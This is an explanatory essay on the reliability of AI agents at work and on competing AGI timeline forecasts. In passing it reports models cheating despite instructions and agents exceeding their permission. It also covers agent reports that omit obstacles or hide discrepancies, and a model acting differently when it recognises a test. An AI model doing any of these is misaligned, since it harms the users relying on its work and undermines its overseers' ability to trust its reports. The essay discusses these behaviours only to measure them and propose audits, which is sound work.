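*R*\* = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the right output *Y* before anyone sees the request *X*, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is how much the request reduces it. Suppose the owner's folder could have eight equally likely layouts, so *H*(*Y*) is three bits. If her request rules out all but two, it supplies two of the three bits, so the ceiling is 67%. Asking which of the two she wants supplies the last bit and raises the ceiling to 100%. If she has no preference yet, asking can't reveal one, and Majumdar counts that part of the gap as impossible to close.

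A request may also leave out what the agent is permitted to do. For example, a business owner may ask an agent to "sort out the missing invoices" without saying whether it can write to her suppliers.

Unclear instructions probably cause many ordinary disappointments with models' work, and Anthropic's configuration errors show that developers can also set up a job badly. But these problems can't explain why a model ignores a clear instruction not to cheat, so the most blatant cases seem to result mainly from training. To prevent them, developers would have to find a reward that agents can't earn by cheating, and more computing power doesn't provide such a reward.

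### How much help agents need at work

The most detailed figures on agents in real jobs come from OpenAI. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

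By November, OpenAI had more data showing that its agents' estimated rate of success without help on four-to-eight-hour tasks had risen from 13% in March to 35% in October. For two-to-four-hour tasks, it had risen from 23% to 46%. This is rapid progress, though about two thirds of the longer tasks still failed or needed a person.

Agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026). If they learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise without the agents becoming more capable.

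Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer assisted by a model from 2024. Each researcher now runs the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day. But some complained that agents lack judgement about which research is worthwhile and produce poor work that people have to review closely. If reviewing takes a tenth as long as the agents' work, a researcher would spend more than half of each working day on it. At some point, supervision limits how much a person can delegate, and only more trustworthy agents can raise that limit.

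Epoch AI tested six newer models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index, so strong benchmark results were apparently not enough to meet that standard.

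Even capable tools can slow people down. In a METR trial, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced software developers 19% slower, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Those tools are far out of date, and the faster progress METR found at Anthropic suggests that AI has become much more useful to experts since then. The trial is still a good reason to measure finished work and the time people spend correcting it, rather than how much an agent produces.

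### The record a reliable partner would need

If agents are to take on longer jobs without becoming more likely to seriously depart from the user's wishes, their hourly rate of such departures must fall at least as fast as job length grows. Suppose an agent oversteps its permission on average once in every 1,000 hours of work, measured by how long the work would take a person. The risk is 0.1% on a one-hour job but 3.9% on a 40-hour job. To keep the risk at 0.1% on the longer job, the developer would have to cut the hourly rate about fortyfold.

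A time horizon can't show whether this is happening, because METR's usual rule counts honest failures and detected cheating the same way. An agent that reports it couldn't reconcile a set of accounts has failed at the task, but its owner can still trust it, whereas hiding the discrepancy would be much worse. Evaluators would need to report these outcomes separately, along with how often the agent acted without permission and how often it stopped to ask when it should have.

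It takes many jobs to show that an agent rarely oversteps. If it completes *n* independent jobs without overstepping, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such jobs. Reviewers would have to check the log for each job, since the agent's report may leave out obstacles it met.

Tests alone won't be enough, because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, according to the safety document that Mowshowitz quotes. Reviewers could examine a random sample of ordinary jobs from customers who agree to it. The sample should include jobs where the quickest way to finish was to exceed the agent's permission, and jobs where the right decision was to stop.

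A falling rate would show that developers were making better partners. To show that scale caused the fall, they would again have to compare small and large models trained with the same rewards, this time on jobs of the same length.

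## When forecasters expect such systems, and why they disagree

Published forecasts of AGI and systems close to it range from 2027 to 2116. Much of that range arises because forecasters are often answering different questions, but their dates can also differ when the question is the same.

### What each forecast asks

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have,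 by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two well-known questions about general AI. "Weakly general" AI has to pass several tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. The "first general AI system" has to pass a much harder Turing test and assemble a model car. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gives answers from a panel of experts and from superforecasters, people with excellent records of short-term prediction. The table also includes the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, run by the research group AI Impacts.

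| Forecast | When made | What has to happen | Median or other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | November 2026 | SAR, if nobody deliberately slows progress | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures | November 2026 | TED-AI, on the same condition | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
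| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

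FRI's dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, which makes them earlier than they would otherwise be. The panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

Surveys also go out of date. Sarma and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts published another survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, when the best models had a time horizon of about 40 minutes.

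### How AI Futures arrived at 2027

AI Futures has changed its dates repeatedly. The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That was the authors' most likely single year, though many readers took it for their median. A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and 15% in each of the next two years. Her most likely year would be 2027, but her median would be the end of 2029, when the chances add up to 50%.

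In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. An important reason was that the AI Futures Project now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. By April 2026, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI system good enough that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

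In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained a simple way to estimate that date. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers today, and *U* the factor that an Automated Coder would provide. If the quantity *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*t* = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were *u* = 2, *d* = 5 months and *U* = 20, which give a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. The answer depends heavily on *u*, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an April survey, which would cut the wait to 13 months. A METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With *u* at 1.2, the wait would be 33 months.

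The group also extrapolated from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the forecasters had chosen the inputs for all three, and AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts sharply. Eli Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of an SAR before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median was about 2030. By November 10, everyone in the group thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

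The forecasters used several methods to reach their estimate. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters also took their existing model, discarded every simulated future without the 1.7-fold speed-up, and got a median of February 2027 from the rest. This is a reasonable way to update a model, but it relies on a small number of simulations that were improbable under the original model. The forecasters had not worked out why the model was wrong, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

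Most of the methods also depend on METR's estimates or Anthropic's statements about itself, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. METR's figure for AI's contribution could also be too high, and outsiders can't check it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many of those who revised their forecasts should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this pace.

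### Extrapolating to a month of work

A reader can make a rough forecast without any of these models, using the length of tasks that agents complete, called their time horizon. METR's Megan Kinniment counts a month of work as 167 hours, according to the Taiwanese report *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主* (張, 2025). A time horizon of *h* hours will reach one working month in *d* × log₂(167/*h*) months if it doubles every *d* months.

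In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025 and 210 days over the longer run, so the table uses doubling times of four and seven months. The first two rows start from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The third starts in October 2026 from Naam's estimate for OpenAI's internal research tasks.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
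|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 3.4 | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (early 2028) |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 5.8 | 23 months (early 2028) | 40 months (mid-2029) |
| 16 minutes at 80% success, OpenAI's own work | 9.3 | 37 months (late 2029) | 65 months (early 2032) |

Naam puts Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success at 4 hours instead of 3.1. Using that figure would shorten the waits in the second row to about 22 and 38 months. METR's own mid-2025 projection at 50% success was early 2030, two or three years later than the dates in the first row.

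The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, with no extra boost from AI research and no deliberate slowdown. The first row also uses 16 hours as the measured value, although METR reported it as a minimum. The first two rows assume that a month of real work resembles METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained software engineering. The 2025 essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that, for this reason, the METR trend is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

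How soon AI can do a month of work depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents completing very large programming jobs with fairly simple scaffolding when the results were easy to check. Agents may already be able to do a month of work on such jobs. The third row shows how far away that could be for research inside an AI company, and even that row may be too optimistic. Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

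The dates in the table are not forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A system that succeeded half the time on month-long programming jobs could still be unable to do much of what a lawyer or a teacher does. Even if a system failed only one such job in five, its owner might not learn of a failure until the month was over.

### Different targets and different standards

Definitions explain a lot of the disagreement, but not all of it. An SAR only has to do AI research, whereas Metaculus's harder question requires robotics and the 2023 survey covers every task. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording the same question can move the median by 10 to 15 years. They also find that people with similar training, who work at the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

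Forecasters also differ in how reliable they think a system has to be. In the first two rows of the table, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds 9 to 17 months to the wait. If Mythos Preview's horizon was about 10 minutes at 99% success, as the curve in the previous section implies, the wait for a system that can do a month of work at that rate would be 40 to 70 months. Someone who uses an agent to write test programs can accept a lower rate because she will notice when a program fails, but a business owner who leaves her accounts with an agent for a month needs a rate closer to 99%.

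Feedback from AI research matters even more. Suppose an SAR is 24 months away at today's pace. If better AI speeds up progress so that the pace doubles every 12 months, the SAR will arrive in about 15 months. If each improvement is harder to find and the pace halves every 12 months, it will never arrive, because all future progress will add up to only about 17 months' worth at today's pace. Today's data could look almost the same in both cases. AI Futures expects something like the first. Naam, who thinks the feedback is much too weak to sustain itself, expects something closer to the second, though not necessarily a complete halt.

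Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three archetypes and trace the forecasters' positions to three questions: whether scaling and current architectures can produce the necessary capabilities, how quickly capabilities will rise, and how fast AI will spread through society. The second is largely a question of feedback. The archetype they call scaling maximalists is optimistic about the first question and expects AI to speed up progress by helping with research. Reliability affects all three, since an unreliable agent is less capable, less useful to researchers and less attractive to customers.

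### What AI researchers said about scaling

The most quoted evidence on the first of these cruxes is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The result shows that many researchers doubted scaling, but the question's wording leaves it unclear which kind they doubted. Some respondents may have taken "scaling up" to mean larger pretraining runs and so rejected only strict scaling, which few people defend, while others may have counted reinforcement learning and inference compute as current approaches and so rejected broad scaling. The question also didn't cover dates. Hassabis, who guesses that AGI will take one or two more breakthroughs, could have given the same answer as the majority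 and still expected AGI soon.

The survey's age also limits it, because the 76% is good evidence of opinion in early 2025 but weak evidence of what researchers think now. When AAAI published the survey, the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour, and nobody had seen models do well on unfamiliar games or solve open problems in research mathematics. Some respondents would probably answer differently today, but others had reasons that still apply, such as models' lack of continual learning.

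### AI as a normal technology

The strongest case for expecting slow change doesn't depend on doubts about scaling. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish three processes: inventing better methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. A breakthrough speeds up the first, but the other two have their own limits.

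Electric motors, for example, were available for about 40 years before they raised factory productivity much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around them. Developers also have to show that AI works in places where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases when hospitals tried it. Developers can learn from such failures, but only as fast as people can safely allow them to happen. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so a system can't learn it without working there.

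This argument fits the autonomous partner well. It takes about 3,000 checked jobs to rule out a rate of one serious overstep in a thousand, and a firm that gave its agent 20 jobs a week would need nearly three years to collect them. The owner might be sensible to withhold full control until then, even if the agent was excellent from the first day, and a better benchmark score would do little to shorten the wait.

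But many firms could pool their records and collect data on 3,000 jobs in a day, although each firm would still have to learn how the agent behaves in its own office. Agents also require less workplace redesign than electric motors did, because they can use the programs and documents that people already use. Karpathy's switch to coding agents took only weeks.

The more serious objection is that AI companies can adopt their own systems without waiting for hospitals, factories or regulators. If those systems speed up research, capabilities could advance far ahead of the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy and AI Futures' account of the companies could therefore both be right. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better evidence against early automation of all occupations than against an early SAR. Naam's figures give their argument some support even inside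 the companies, since agents there still complete only short tasks reliably.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Recent forecasters predict over shorter periods, which makes their forecasts easier to check, and they have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

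Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, only about six months later than in the fast scenario.

Cotra (2026) describes the opposite mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The forecast may never be clearly resolved, because METR's tests can't reliably measure horizons that long.

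AI 2027 made predictions specific enough for its publisher, AI Futures Project, to grade. In August, the group judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described, and the leading American companies were less secure than it had assumed. The estimated speed-up of AI research was far behind schedule. By November, after METR's report, the group calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Anthropic may have accelerated that much, but such a large swing in three months also shows how uncertain the estimates are.

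Anthropic had said that it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely, and recent evidence supports that view. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish relayed METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his.

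These results suggest that forecasters can often predict to within about a year when a trend will reach a given level, if that level is close. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities to trust. They suggest watching for signs that would require revising longer forecasts, such as agents completing several-week software projects alone, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

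### Deliberate slowdowns

A forecast can also fail because people act on it. AI Futures now forecasts what would happen if companies went as fast as they technically could. It admits that its earlier forecasts were unclear about this and that its forecasters hadn't thought much about it. Forecasters on Metaculus and in the surveys predict when something will actually happen, so they have to allow for pauses, laws and wars.

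Suppose a forecaster gives an SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody intervenes, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. Her overall estimate is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Without contradicting herself, she could tell one interviewer that an SAR is likely in 2027, assuming no intervention, and another that it is unlikely, allowing for a slowdown.

Such a slowdown is possible. Amodei called for one in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. President Trump and Nvidia head Jensen Huang opposed it. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that Amodei has since set out what he wants from legislation, and that OpenAI has offered its perplexity figures as one way to measure the pace of progress.

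The effect on dates would depend on which activities companies slowed down. If they delayed releases but kept training, an SAR could still arrive inside a company on schedule, but the public would wait longer for it. If they halved their rate of progress, the remaining progress would take twice as long. Anthropic would come close to halving its rate by returning to its pace before October 2025.

### No forecast asks about intentions

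None of the forecasts in the table measures intention tracking. An agent could satisfy OpenAI's target or either Metaculus question without noticing that a person had changed her mind. The broader definitions cover it indirectly, since a system can hardly outperform the best professionals in every office job if it keeps misunderstanding clients. But nobody has asked forecasters when agents will check with people at the right moments, or when they will stop exceeding their permission.

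The faster progress may not extend to these abilities. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned it might apply only to well-specified tasks and not to "messy" ones. Work that depends on what somebody privately wants is among the messiest kinds.

An autonomous partner could therefore arrive before or after the dates in the table. It could come sooner for ordinary jobs, because an assistant that sorts accounts doesn't have to outperform the world's best AI researchers, and training on whole conversations may be enough. It could also come much later than an SAR. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align an SAR, so the extremely capable system they predict for 2027 might not do what people want.

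Poor intention tracking could also push back the forecast dates. In the August update, Brendan Halstead of AI Futures thought it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" would become the bottleneck for automating coding. A company can't dismiss its engineers if it needs them to check whether the agents did what it asked. He suggested that if technical skill keeps improving but trustworthiness doesn't, the speed-up from AI might stop growing as fast as the extrapolations assume.
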